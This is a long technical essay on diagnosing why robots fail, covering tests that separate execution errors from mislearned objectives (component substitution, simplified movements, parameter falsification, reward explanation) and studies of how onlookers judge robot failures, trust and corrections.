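Still, people routinely tell incompetence from bad intentions. A commenter makes this objection in the comments on *2-D Robustness*, an online essay that treats capability and alignment as separate dimensions of how well a system copes with new situations. Even infants show this ability. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* describes experiments in which infants responded differently to an adult who was unwilling to please them than to one who was unable to, although the outcome was the same. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’* reports a study in which infants aged 14 to 18 months copied an adult's action more often when the adult said "There!" than when the adult said "Whoops!"

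Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this, but argue that the theorem applies to people as well as machines. People who agree about someone's aims must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The agreement has limits, since one study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

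Research on dogs supports this answer. The psychologist Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two objects, then swapped the objects' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand took its old path to the other object than when it took a new path to the old object, which suggests they expected it to pursue the same object. The logic is the same as in moving the rack. *Unwilling or unable?* reports a similar pattern in dogs when they watched a person approach and touch an object, but not when a black box did the same. Since the person and the box made the same approach, the difference probably came from what the dogs expected of each.

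The objection is therefore right about everyday life, but it doesn't refute the theorem. People can judge robots the same way only if the assumptions they bring are true. A robot doesn't say "Whoops!" unless someone has programmed it to, and a badly miscalibrated arm may still move smoothly and without hesitation.

Engineers can at least state their assumptions and test some of them. One way is to measure a system's abilities separately before judging its behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with language models and found that most did not fully use the abilities they had shown on subtasks. Attributing this to a lack of goal-directedness assumes that a model that can do each part separately can also combine them. Any claim that a robot could have used the left-hand rack because it can grasp mugs and reach that far relies on the same assumption.

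Many robot planners improve a rough path in small steps, so in an unfamiliar scene they can get stuck on a bad path even though the reward function is correct. The commenter on *2-D Robustness* calls this a clear failure of capability but admits that one could always call it a wrong objective by finding a different reward function that the bad path happens to maximize. The commenter thinks this relabeling goes too far, and that seems right for the robot's builder, who can read the actual reward function, score a better path with it and confirm that the search missed a higher total. An onlooker who sees only a robot arm stopping short of a rack can't make these checks.

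## Tests that isolate the faulty part

To find the cause of a failure, a robot's builder can replace one component's output with a correct one, make the movement easier while keeping the goal, or vary the settings of the failed action. If the robot has a learned reward function, the builder can also check that function directly. Each test rules out different causes.

### Replacing one component's output

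Component substitution comes from research on image-captioning software. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a captioning system with three components. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model turns those words alone into 500 possible captions, and a reranker picks the caption that best fits the picture.

Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct a component's output by hand, because building a better version of any component would have taken a lot of work. They then fed the corrected output back into the captioning system and had workers rate the final captions. Earlier researchers had replaced components with people to measure how much harm each component's faults did, but Nushi and colleagues did it to predict which repairs would help most.

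| Component corrected by hand | Satisfactory captions, 1,000 pictures | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the system's designers had assumed. The full set of corrections and ratings needed to find this out cost only $1,850.

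If a substitution prevents a failure, correcting that component is enough to prevent it without changing the others. But other components may also be at fault. The reranker comes last, so workers who corrected it could reject bad captions caused by the detector and the language model. Similarly, a person who guides a robot's arm to the left-hand rack makes up for every earlier fault. Even a perfect reranker could not always pick a good caption, because for 19.2% of the pictures most workers found none among the ten options.

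### Entangled components and fixes that backfire

Nushi and colleagues call components entangled when they influence each other so closely that no single one can be blamed for an error. In one of their examples, an image caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector output "blender" with a low score, the language model generated an implausible sentence containing the word, and the reranker selected that sentence despite the low score.

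Correcting a component can make the result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes two other ways this can happen. The later component may be too simple to use the better input, or it may need more training examples than it has.

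A robot can have both problems at once. Suppose a rack can catch a mug that lands up to 3 centimetres off. The camera's estimate of the rack's position is off by 4 centimetres, and the arm stops 4 centimetres from the position it is sent to.

| Direction of the errors | Nothing corrected | Camera corrected | Arm corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the right | Misses by 8 cm | Misses by 4 cm | Misses by 4 cm | Lands in the rack |
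| Camera to the right, arm to the left | Lands in the rack | Misses by 4 cm | Misses by 4 cm | Lands in the rack |

When both errors point to the right, correcting only one doesn't fix the failure, so an engineer who tests one component at a time might wrongly conclude that neither is faulty. When the errors cancel out, the robot works until someone repairs the camera, and the repair looks like the cause of the failure. Engineers therefore need to test corrections together as well as separately.

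### Substitution in navigating robots

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies substitution to agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. It divides each agent's work into perception, memory, planning and decision (choosing the next move). When an agent fails, the method searches for steps where a component's output was wrong. It corrects one of these outputs, keeps everything before that step and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent now succeeds, that error counts as a cause of the failure. If several errors qualify, the method attributes the failure to the earliest.

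The rerun makes this test stronger than reading a log. *NovaPlan* (2026), a system for robot arms, attributes a failure to the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use, such as a distorted depth estimate. This is quicker than a rerun, but it doesn't establish that a better estimate would have made the attempt succeed.

Correcting the blamed component repaired between 81% and 97% of failures, depending on the agent and the component. Decision errors were the easiest to repair and memory errors the hardest. An error counts as a cause only if correcting it turns the failure into a success, so these rates should be 100%. It is unclear why they are lower, though some runs may have gone differently when repeated.

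This method would have trouble recognising a wrong objective. The correct plans come from an expert program that has a map of the building and a route to the right destination. If an agent plans a perfect route to the wrong room, replacing its plan also replaces its goal, and the method will report a planning error. To tell a wrong goal from a planning error, an engineer would have to give the agent's own planner the correct destination. If the planner then finds a good route, the fault was in the goal. The method also needs a correct output for every component, which is much easier to get in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

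When researchers can't replace a component, they can check whether its output was right and compare that with the final result. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with vision-language models planning routes past obstacles such as low barriers and overhanging branches. It recorded whether each model named the right category of obstacle and whether its proposed movements reached the goal without a collision. The table shows four of the seven models, and its last two columns are derived from the other columns.

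| Model | Right name, success | Right name, failure | Wrong name, success | Wrong name, failure | Success rate after a right name | Success rate after a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 23.3% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | 16.4% | 33.2% | 21.4% | 64% | 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5% | 12.3% | 37.6% | 23.6% | 68% | 61% |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9% | 10.4% | 40.4% | 34.2% | 59% | 54% |

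The benchmark covers several kinds of robot and user, but the success totals match its separate results for drones, so the totals probably cover only drones.

The caption of the original table uses "pure planning failure" for cases where the model names the obstacle correctly but still fails. In the text, however, Hu and colleagues caution that such cases don't isolate movement generation as the cause, because the model may have recognised the obstacle but misjudged where it was, or failed to allow for the kind of user. The number of failures after a wrong name is only an upper limit on the number that perception caused.

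Most of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's failures came after it misnamed the obstacle, but faulty perception may not be the main cause. Across all seven models, success rates after right and wrong names never differed by more than 7 percentage points, and one model did worse after a right name. Correcting the names might therefore repair few of the failures. To find out, researchers would have to tell a model what the obstacle is and run it again.

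### Tracing a failure back through the steps

A failure often becomes visible at a different step from the one that caused it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what kind of record helps to find the cause. Coding agents, which are AI models that write and revise programs, improved a simulated robot's program over several rounds. After each round, an agent received a report on whole attempts, on each movement, or on each skill, meaning a meaningful step in the program such as locating an object or grasping it. The table shows how often the revised programs succeeded in new layouts.

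| Task | Report on whole attempts | Report on each movement | Report on each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a wrench on a hook | 7% | 45% | 90% |
| Packing syringes in a box | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Fitting a gear | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| Inserting a USB-C plug | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Routing a cable | 17% | 0% | 27% |
| Average | 25% | 36% | 52% |

In the wrench task, agents that received only the final outcome kept rewriting the last reach towards the hook, but the error came earlier, when the program wrongly estimated the position of the ring on the wrench. Reports on each skill included what each step had returned, so they contained the wrong estimate. Reports on each movement were less useful for finding this error because estimating a position isn't a movement.

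In the syringe task, by contrast, the final outcome was enough, because a syringe lying across the opening of the box makes the problem obvious. A detailed record also helps only if its reader can interpret it. When models received the same kind of report, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting raised its success rate from 45% to 74% in two rounds, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 45% to 46%. All these tasks had fixed goals, so the agents were looking for execution errors and never had to consider whether the objective was wrong.

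### Making the movement easier

An engineer can also make the movement so easy that execution is unlikely to fail. In the mug example, the engineer could use a wider rack, a slower arm or a mug with a larger handle. If the mug still ends up on the counter, a weak grip probably didn't cause it.

Researchers can remove execution errors in a simulator. In the main experiments of *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from pictures, actions in one simulated domain never fail at random, so a failed task is due to the model rather than chance. An additional experiment gives each action a 10% chance of failing. At that rate, a perfect ten-step plan would succeed only 35% of the time if the robot never retried a step.

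Researchers can score a VLA on an easier part of the same task. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object, whether it grasped the object and whether the robot finished the task. In simulation, a fine-tuned π0 came close to the right object in 84.5% of trials on average, grasped it in 54.4% and finished the task in 30.4%, so most of its failures came after the gripper was near the right object. When the instruction required common sense and the scene contained distracting objects, the gripper came close to the right object in only 38.9% of trials, so most failures came before that point.

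Fang, Zhang and colleagues call the first measure "intention", but it records only where the gripper was. A gripper that passes the correct object on its way to a wrong one also counts. The measure also doesn't cover where the robot was going to put the object, so it would miss a preference for the right-hand rack.

Making a movement easier can also hide a wrong objective. If a robot drops objects because its objective penalizes grip force, rubber finger pads could stop the drops without correcting the objective. And a robot that succeeds at an easy version may still be incapable of the original task. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a VLA succeeded at 80% of short tasks but only 19% of long ones that combined such tasks with moving around a kitchen. Navigation was the main cause of about a quarter of the 81 failures, often because the robot reached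 the right area but stopped where the next action was difficult or impossible. To find out whether an arm can reach the rack, an engineer should therefore test it from the spot where the robot failed.

### Varying the settings of a failed action

Another test slightly changes details of the action, such as the height of the hand or the angle of approach. *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models* (Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer, 2021) presents a version that runs on a model of the action instead of on the robot. The study used a Toyota household robot that had to grasp a drawer handle. The robot had learned from experience the conditions that a successful grasp must meet, such as that the hand must not be too high or too far away.

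If $x$ is the position at which the hand failed, the program samples nearby positions

$$x' \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma)$$

where $\Sigma$ sets how far the samples spread. It then looks for conditions that these positions break. If a slightly higher hand would be too high, the failed grasp was probably close to that limit or beyond it, so height becomes a suspect. If none of the samples breaks a condition, the program increases $\Sigma$ and searches further out. This is what "falsifying" means in the title: the program looks for a nearby position that makes one of the conditions false.

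The robot tried 100 grasps from randomly chosen hand positions and failed 84 times. Mitrevski and colleagues manually labelled 163 causes, since one failure could have several, such as the hand being both too low and too far away. With suitable settings, the program found most of these causes but also named about 20 wrong ones. The researchers then shifted some of the failed positions in the direction opposite to the suspected fault and trained a new model on these corrected examples and the original failures. With this model, the robot succeeded in 37 of 60 new grasps. When the corrections were larger, it succeeded in only 22 of 60.

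The program cannot find a cause that its model leaves out. An earlier version of the model had no condition for being too far from the handle, which turned out to be the most common cause, with 69 cases. The method also assumes that the goal is correct. If the robot successfully grasped the handle of the wrong drawer and someone reported a failure, the program would search until it found a broken condition, and would probably attribute the failure to the position of the hand.

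Varying a robot's real movements has a similar weakness. If shifting the arm 20 centimetres to the left puts the mug in the rack, the robot may have a miscalibrated arm or a learned preference for the right, because the shift would correct for either.

### Checking the learned reward directly

An engineer can tell a wrong reward function from an execution error by examining the scores the function assigns, without moving the robot. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proposes a short list of test questions for a robot that has already learned a reward function or policy. A fixed number of questions can be enough because the tester only needs to know whether the robot's values match a person's, not what its exact reward function is.

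*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses explanations both to check a reward function and to correct it. In its example, a self-driving car learned from drivers who always stopped for a person crossing with dogs, and no dog appeared alone. The car may have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All four reward functions fit the data, but the correct one is to stop for people or dogs.

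The tester picks a familiar situation, here the person with the dogs, and asks for an explanation of its reward. The system returns the reward and a number showing how strongly each feature of the scene affects it. If "dogs" has a low weight on its own, the tester can tell that the car may not stop for a stray dog, without putting one in front of it. When an explanation fails the test, the system shows the explanation of another reward function that might fit the data. The tester picks the better of the two, and the system updates its estimate of the reward function and tries again.

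Some kinds of explanation give more information about the reward function than others. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient with respect to the features is the list of weights, so a single correct gradient from the tester would determine the whole function. Choosing between two explanations provides less information. In the ideal case of random pairs, each choice rules out half of the remaining reward functions on average, so seven choices would rule out about 99%. In the experiments, reaching the best accuracy with weighted sums took about 64 choices.

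A saliency map shows the size of each weight but not its sign, so with five features it can leave up to $2^5 = 32$ possible reward functions. In a simulated version of the dog example, the robot's average reward was −4.19 without explanations, −2.01 with gradients (the best possible was −2.00), and −15.6 with saliency maps. The robot did worst with saliency maps because they showed that dogs mattered but not whether they should raise or lower the reward.

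Mahmud and colleagues ran their tests on five simulated tasks and report no human participants. They assume the tester can recognise correct reasoning about rewards, which ordinary users may find hard. As in the coin example, checking the reward function cannot rule out a mislearned objective.

### A procedure for the misplaced mug

Suppose the robot that left the mug beside the left-hand rack is modular, and its planner uses a learned reward function to choose where to put things. An engineer could test the parts in order, from the request to the gripper, because an early fault can cause errors in every later part. The engineer would keep each correction in place while testing the next part.

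1. Ask the person which place they meant, and check whether anyone else has given the robot a conflicting request. If a housemate asked it to keep that rack free, every part may be working correctly. This step is the same for a VLA.

2. Repeat the attempt several times from the same starting position, and record what each component produces. If the mug usually lands in the rack, the fault is intermittent, perhaps a slipping grip, and a single success after a correction will mean little. If the mug lands in the same wrong place every time, independent random slips become unlikely, as the earlier calculation showed. An engineer can repeat attempts with a VLA too, but it has no goal statement, rack position or planned path to record.

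3. Enter the goal by hand as On(mug, left rack), and mark the correct rack in the camera image. If the mug now lands in the rack, the robot had misread the request or linked it to the wrong place. A VLA has nowhere to enter a goal. The engineer can reword the request or ask for the other rack, but a change in where the arm goes doesn't prove that the network has found the rack, because the new words may trigger a memorized movement.

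4. Replace the estimated positions of the mug and the rack with measured ones. If this works, the fault was in perception. A VLA takes in images and not positions, so the engineer can only make the rack easier to see, for example with coloured tape. The tape may affect the network in other ways.

5. Compare the reward for a mug in the rack with the reward for a mug on the counter. If the counter scores higher, the reward function is wrong, and correcting it should change the plan. If the rack scores higher, ask for an explanation anyway, because the score may depend on the nearby sink. A VLA trained only by imitation has no reward function to question. The engineer can move the sink and the racks separately and see which of them the mug follows.

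6. Score the planned path against one that the engineer has checked. If the checked path scores higher and puts the mug in the rack, the planner's search had failed. A VLA blocks this step, since it doesn't keep a separate plan that the engineer could replace.

7. Measure how far the arm strays from its path, then try a mug that is easier to grip. A constant gap points to calibration, and success with the easier mug points to the grip. With a VLA, the engineer can replay a recorded movement that used to put the mug in the rack, with everything in its original place. If the replay still works, the arm and gripper are probably sound and the fault is in the network, but the test doesn't show which part of the network. A person steering the arm by remote control would be a weaker test, because they could see a calibration error and correct for it.

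8. Once the mug lands in the rack, undo the corrections one at a time. If the failure returns, that correction was necessary. If it doesn't, the correction may have done nothing, or another one may have made up for its absence. With a VLA, the engineer can undo only the changes to the wording and the scene, so this step cannot separate a fault in perception from one in planning.

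## What people conclude when they watch a robot fail

Most people who share a kitchen or a warehouse with a robot can't enter goals by hand or score its planned paths. They can only watch, but they still judge what went wrong and whether to rely on the robot again. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how that judgment depends on the kind of failure in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*.

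### Betting on a robot after it fails

The study had 326 participants, who watched online videos of a robot arm. Its task was to put a disposable plastic water bottle in a bin. Each participant saw one of 11 opening videos. One showed a success, and five showed failures modelled on Reason's slips, lapses and mistakes:

- Slip: the gripper didn't open, so it pushed the bottle instead of picking it up.
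- Lapse: the arm moved to the bottle, froze for 15 seconds and went back to its resting position.
- Mistake with a thermos: the arm put a reusable thermos in the bin.
- Mistake with a stapler: the arm put a stapler in the bin.
- Mistake with a marker: the arm put a marker pen in a mug.

The remaining five videos showed the same failures, each followed immediately by a success. Everyone then watched two more successes.

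Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. Violette and colleagues counted the rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, and called the result perceived reliability. If someone first bet on the robot with a confidence of 3, then on the coin with a confidence of 2, their score would change by −5. The table shows the average change from before the opening video to after it.

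| Failure in the opening video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Marker in the mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

Participants lost the most confidence when the robot fumbled or froze, and the least when it competently handled the wrong object. After the thermos video, they were on average as willing to bet on the robot as before, although anyone who had bet on it had just lost $2. Of the 30 people who saw only the slip, 14 cited the failure as a reason to bet against the robot, as did 12 of the 28 who saw only the freeze. Only 5 of 26 did so after the thermos video, and 3 of 30 after the stapler video.

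The statistical evidence for a difference between the five failures is weak. The test gave a p-value of 0.034, but Violette and colleagues had planned three tests, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. The averages are also imprecise, with standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9 points. The gap between the slip and the thermos is about 2.9 standard errors, but the gap between the slip and the marker is only about 1.5, which could easily be chance. Earlier research is also mixed, and Violette and colleagues cite one study in which slips and mistakes had the same effect on trust.

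Participants in this online video study also couldn't intervene, whereas a person in the room might have stopped the arm before the thermos reached the bin. The study used one task, and a person steered the arm by remote control in every video, so no robot had learned a wrong objective. The bets may also partly reflect participants' guesses about what the researchers would count as a success. Violette and colleagues think this mattered little, because only 6% of participants disagreed with them about whether the robot had succeeded. But most of those disagreements were about the thermos video, which had the most striking result.

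### Wrong objects that look like success or clumsiness

Of the people who saw only the thermos failure, 42% answered that the robot had successfully moved the plastic bottle to the bin, although the bottle was still on the table. Violette and colleagues had originally planned only this mistake, and they added the stapler and the marker after seeing how many people took the failure for a success.

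A robot that smoothly does nearly the right thing can therefore fail without anyone noticing, and if it learns from corrections, it won't receive one. For example, if the robot was asked to put the mug in the left-hand rack but places it neatly in the right-hand one, someone who only half remembers the request may think it succeeded. They would be much more likely to notice a failure if the robot dropped the mug beside the left-hand rack.

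People who notice a failure may still describe it as a motor problem. The survey asked whether the robot had "difficulty physically moving the water bottle", a question meant to identify the slip. The answers of 29% of participants didn't match the video they had seen, mainly because they reported physical difficulty after a freeze or a mistake. The wording may have encouraged this, since a robot that leaves the bottle on the table has, in a sense, had difficulty moving it. But an engineer given that description by a user would probably check the gripper first.

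It is unclear why the marker did more damage than the thermos or the stapler. Violette and colleagues suggest that people may forgive a wrong object more readily if it resembles the right one, or if it goes to the right place. People may also give partial credit for the half of the task the robot got right. The marker video changed both the object and the destination, so the study can't separate these explanations. One participant who saw the stapler video distinguished between the robot's skill and its choice of object, writing "I know it is capable but not sure overall."

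Confidence recovered quickly. After two more successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, though people who had first seen only a failure were still less confident on average (3.88 against 4.58). One of them reasoned that the error "has been resolved". But two successes in an unchanged scene are weak evidence of how the robot will behave when someone rearranges the table.

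### Unable or unwilling

Some participants thought the robot with the marker had disobeyed. Violette and colleagues connect this to a distinction in trust research between ability (what someone can do) and motivation (what they are trying to do).

The distinction resembles the one between execution errors and wrong objectives, but disobedience also implies that the robot understood the request and rejected it. A robot that learned to favour the right-hand rack, or one that misread "left", has not done that. Someone who sees disobedience is right that the gripper isn't at fault, but may respond by repeating the request more firmly, which would not change what the robot learned in training.

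People judge ability and motivation separately when they know the cause. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students carried out simulated military missions behind a human or robot partner that was supposed to steer them away from explosives. In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, and the partner later blamed either a weak sensor or its own decision to take the quickest route. Students rated the partner's ability and benevolence (concern for the students' interests) on five-point scales.

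| Rating | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, weak sensor | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, quickest route | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, weak sensor | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, quickest route | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The two explanations affected perceived ability similarly but moved perceived benevolence in opposite directions, and the results did not differ between human and robot partners. Before the explanation, the ratings were almost identical because the students had seen the same explosion and could not tell a bad sensor from a risky priority.

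### Movements that show what a blocked robot was trying to do

Designers can make a robot's goal easier to see. Suppose a robot grasps a cup that is too heavy to lift and stops. An onlooker may not know whether its goal was to lift the cup, push it or touch it. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a way for the robot to continue with a movement that shows both what it was trying to do and why it can't.

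The hand is stuck, so the rest of the arm imitates the movement that the hand would have made. With the heavy cup, the hand stays where it is and the elbow rises. With a shelf that won't budge, the elbow, shoulder and base all move towards the shelf. A program finds the movement by solving

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi}\ \sum_{b} d\big(\phi_b(\xi_T) - \phi_b(\xi_0),\ x_d - x_f\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \xi_{t+1} - \xi_t \rVert^2$$

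Here $\xi$ is a sequence of arm postures from $\xi_0$ to $\xi_T$, and $\phi_b$ gives the position of a body point $b$, such as the elbow. The hand is stuck at $x_f$ and should have reached $x_d$, so $x_d - x_f$ is the movement it couldn't make. The function $d$ is low when a body point moves far in that direction. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes jerky motion. The program considers only movements that keep the hand at $x_f$ and avoid collisions.

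The robot makes this movement quickly, returns more slowly, and does so three times. Kwon and colleagues chose the speed and the repetition after two preliminary studies of 60 people each.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot attempting one of five impossible tasks: lifting a heavy cup, pushing a fixed shelf forwards or sideways, opening a locked cabinet or turning a locked door handle. Half saw the new movements, and the other half saw the robot repeat the failing action, for example by reaching for the cup, backing away and reaching again.

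Given four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the new movements ranked the right one first, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. The improvement was largest for the shelf, because a hand resting against a shelf is little evidence of the goal, while a hand closing around a cup already suggests lifting.

People found the cause harder to identify. They ranked five possible causes: the true one (such as the cup's weight), a lack of strength, a breakdown or software crash, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission. The new movements raised the true cause from an average rank of 3.02 to 1.98. Kwon and colleagues treat lack of strength as a reasonable answer too, because people can't tell a heavy cup from a weak arm by the movement. An owner would still have to find out which it was before deciding whether to empty the cup or replace a motor.

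The method covers only failures in which the hand reaches a certain point and can't continue, not failed grasps or perception errors. It also requires the robot to know that it is stuck and where it was trying to move its hand. If that destination were wrong, the movement would show the wrong goal, which could help an onlooker spot the error. But a robot that puts a mug in the wrong rack without obstruction never gets stuck, so it wouldn't make this movement.

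People may also distrust a movement made only for show. In *ELEGNT* (2025), a lamp-like robot stretched towards a note before reporting that it had failed. One participant thought it "seemed to struggle", while another disliked how it gathered momentum because this looked fake.

### What people want explained after a failed handover

An onlooker can also mistake a physical limit for unwillingness. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (Han and Yanco, 2020), 372 people watched a video in which someone asks a robot to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of the robot's reach, but the participants didn't know this. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at the cup and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions, it also shook its head.

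Participants in Han and Yanco's study interpreted the robot's headshake as disobedience, even though its arm was too short to reach the cup. They also found the purpose of the arm movement unclear. This seems to conflict with the results of Kwon and colleagues, but repeatedly reaching for a cup is closer to the repeated failures in Kwon's study than to the movements Kwon and colleagues designed. The studies also measured different things. Kwon and colleagues tested whether people could identify the robot's goal, while Han and Yanco asked whether people wanted an explanation. Someone can guess that a robot is trying to take the cup and still wonder why it doesn't.

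Participants wanted an explanation in all six versions, and *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* (Han, Phillips and Yanco, 2021) replicated this result 15 months later. People wanted to know why the robot had failed. If it shook its head without moving its arm, they also wanted to know why it had disobeyed. If it kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do, and if it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour.

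Han and Yanco also sorted participants' reasons for wanting an explanation. The most common reason, given by 98 people, was that the robot hadn't done what they expected. In 82 answers, people wanted to know whether the robot would do the task, would do it correctly or was capable of it, so this category mixes questions about goals with questions about ability. Another 43 people wanted to fix the robot or get help for it, and 21 wanted to correct something they had done themselves. Both groups would need an explanation that identified the cause well enough to guide a correction.

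People find some execution errors more surprising than others. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024), 24 people watched in person as a robot failed to pick up blocks. They found it more unexpected when the robot reached for a block that wasn't there than when a block was too far away or too large, by about one point on a seven-point scale. Onlookers can see that a block is far away or large, but they can't see that the robot's software has mistakenly detected one, so the reach may appear to have no purpose.

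### How expectations change the corrections people give

A robot that learns from people's reactions depends on people to notice its failures and respond, but everyday reactions are an unreliable guide. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks and programmed it to make occasional errors, such as forgetting the cup. People laughed in response to 35% of its errors, but they also laughed for other reasons in 33% of all visits. Laughter alone would therefore be a poor sign that something had gone wrong, and an even poorer sign of what had gone wrong.

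A push on the arm is a clearer signal, but it depends on what people expect of the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes in holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script. The robot headed for the correct hole in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

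| | Robot usually right | Robot usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Coming successes that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust the better robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people instead hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

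This matters if a robot treats a lack of correction as approval. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of the 64 attempts each person watched. At the rates in the table, people did not correct about 5 of these 48 attempts, and they also did not correct nearly all of the 16 good ones, so roughly a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. For the better robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that silence is less reliable with the better robot, because they report that 7.1% of its uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 4.1% for the poor robot. Those percentages don't fit the rates in the table, and it is unclear why.

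The study also varied how legible the robot's motion was, meaning how early an observer could tell where it was going. Some participants saw the arm take short, direct paths, some saw it exaggerate its path towards the intended hole, and some saw it start towards holes it didn't plan to use. With direct or exaggerated paths, people corrected the better robot when about 15% of its path remained, and the poor one when less than 5% remained. Legibility had no detectable effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. With only 10 people in each combination of competence and motion, the study could have missed a modest effect.

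People who pushed the robot harder tended to give slightly more precise corrections, which supports a common assumption in learning algorithms. The link was weaker when the poorly performing robot exaggerated its path than when it moved directly, so harder pushes aren't always more precise.

Half of the robot's planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, which looks like a wrong objective, and half missed the holes entirely, which looks like bad aim. Wang and colleagues analysed them together, so their results don't show whether people are slower to correct one kind than the other. The misleading paths also complicate learning from corrections, because someone who pushed the arm away from a hole it was only passing would have corrected an objective the robot didn't have.

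## Whether explanations help people name the cause

After a failure, a robot can give an explanation, such as a sentence, a picture or an example of a scene in which it would have succeeded. How much this helps people identify the cause depends on which causes they have to choose between. For example, someone who learns to tell whether a cup was hidden or out of reach may still be unable to tell when the robot was looking for the wrong cup.

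### Robots that stop partway

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested explanations for a robot that halts mid-task. A simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, had to carry an object such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons. For example, the object might be missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects, or the software that drives the robot might have a fault.

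Participants first diagnosed six failures without help. They then diagnosed 12 more, with one of four kinds of explanation or none. The simplest kind gave only the failed action (the robot couldn't find the object). The others added the context (something was hiding the object), the last action that had worked (the robot had finished scanning), or both.

People were better at naming the cause when they got explanations with context than when they got explanations without it or no explanation. The version with both additions helped most and was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the pictures. The evidence that explanations helped people choose a solution was weaker.

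Explanations with context told people that the object was hidden, so it is unsurprising that they could then name this as the cause. Explanations that named only the failed action helped much less, which is a more useful finding. People also needed to know why the robot couldn't find the object. The groups were small, with 13 to 15 people each.

A second study, with 41 people, used explanations generated by a trained network. People named causes about as well with these as with the scripted ones, but the test favoured the network because Das and colleagues had trained ten versions and chosen the one that did best on the same 12 office scenes participants then saw.

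A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a good response. In *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova (2020) asked 200 people to help a real Fetch robot that had run into trouble in a mock apartment. The robot had to reach the couch with a cup in its gripper. At each step, people could pick from 11 diagnoses and had to choose one of 17 actions, and a prerecorded video showed the result. Each person received suggested diagnoses, suggested actions, both or neither.

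The median participant given fully accurate diagnosis suggestions picked a correct diagnosis 86% of the time but the best action only 50% of the time. The median participant given fully accurate action suggestions picked the best action 76% of the time, and all 20 people in that group completed the task.

One of the faults resembled a wrong objective. The task description said the cup was on the kitchen counter when it was on the dining table, which Banerjee and colleagues call a misspecified task. But the robot had the right goal, to bring the cup to the couch, and only the cup's location was wrong. In another scenario, a jug hid the cup from the robot, and the two failures looked much the same on video. The main analysis adjusts for the scenario instead of comparing scenarios, so it doesn't show whether suggestions helped people tell these two failures apart.

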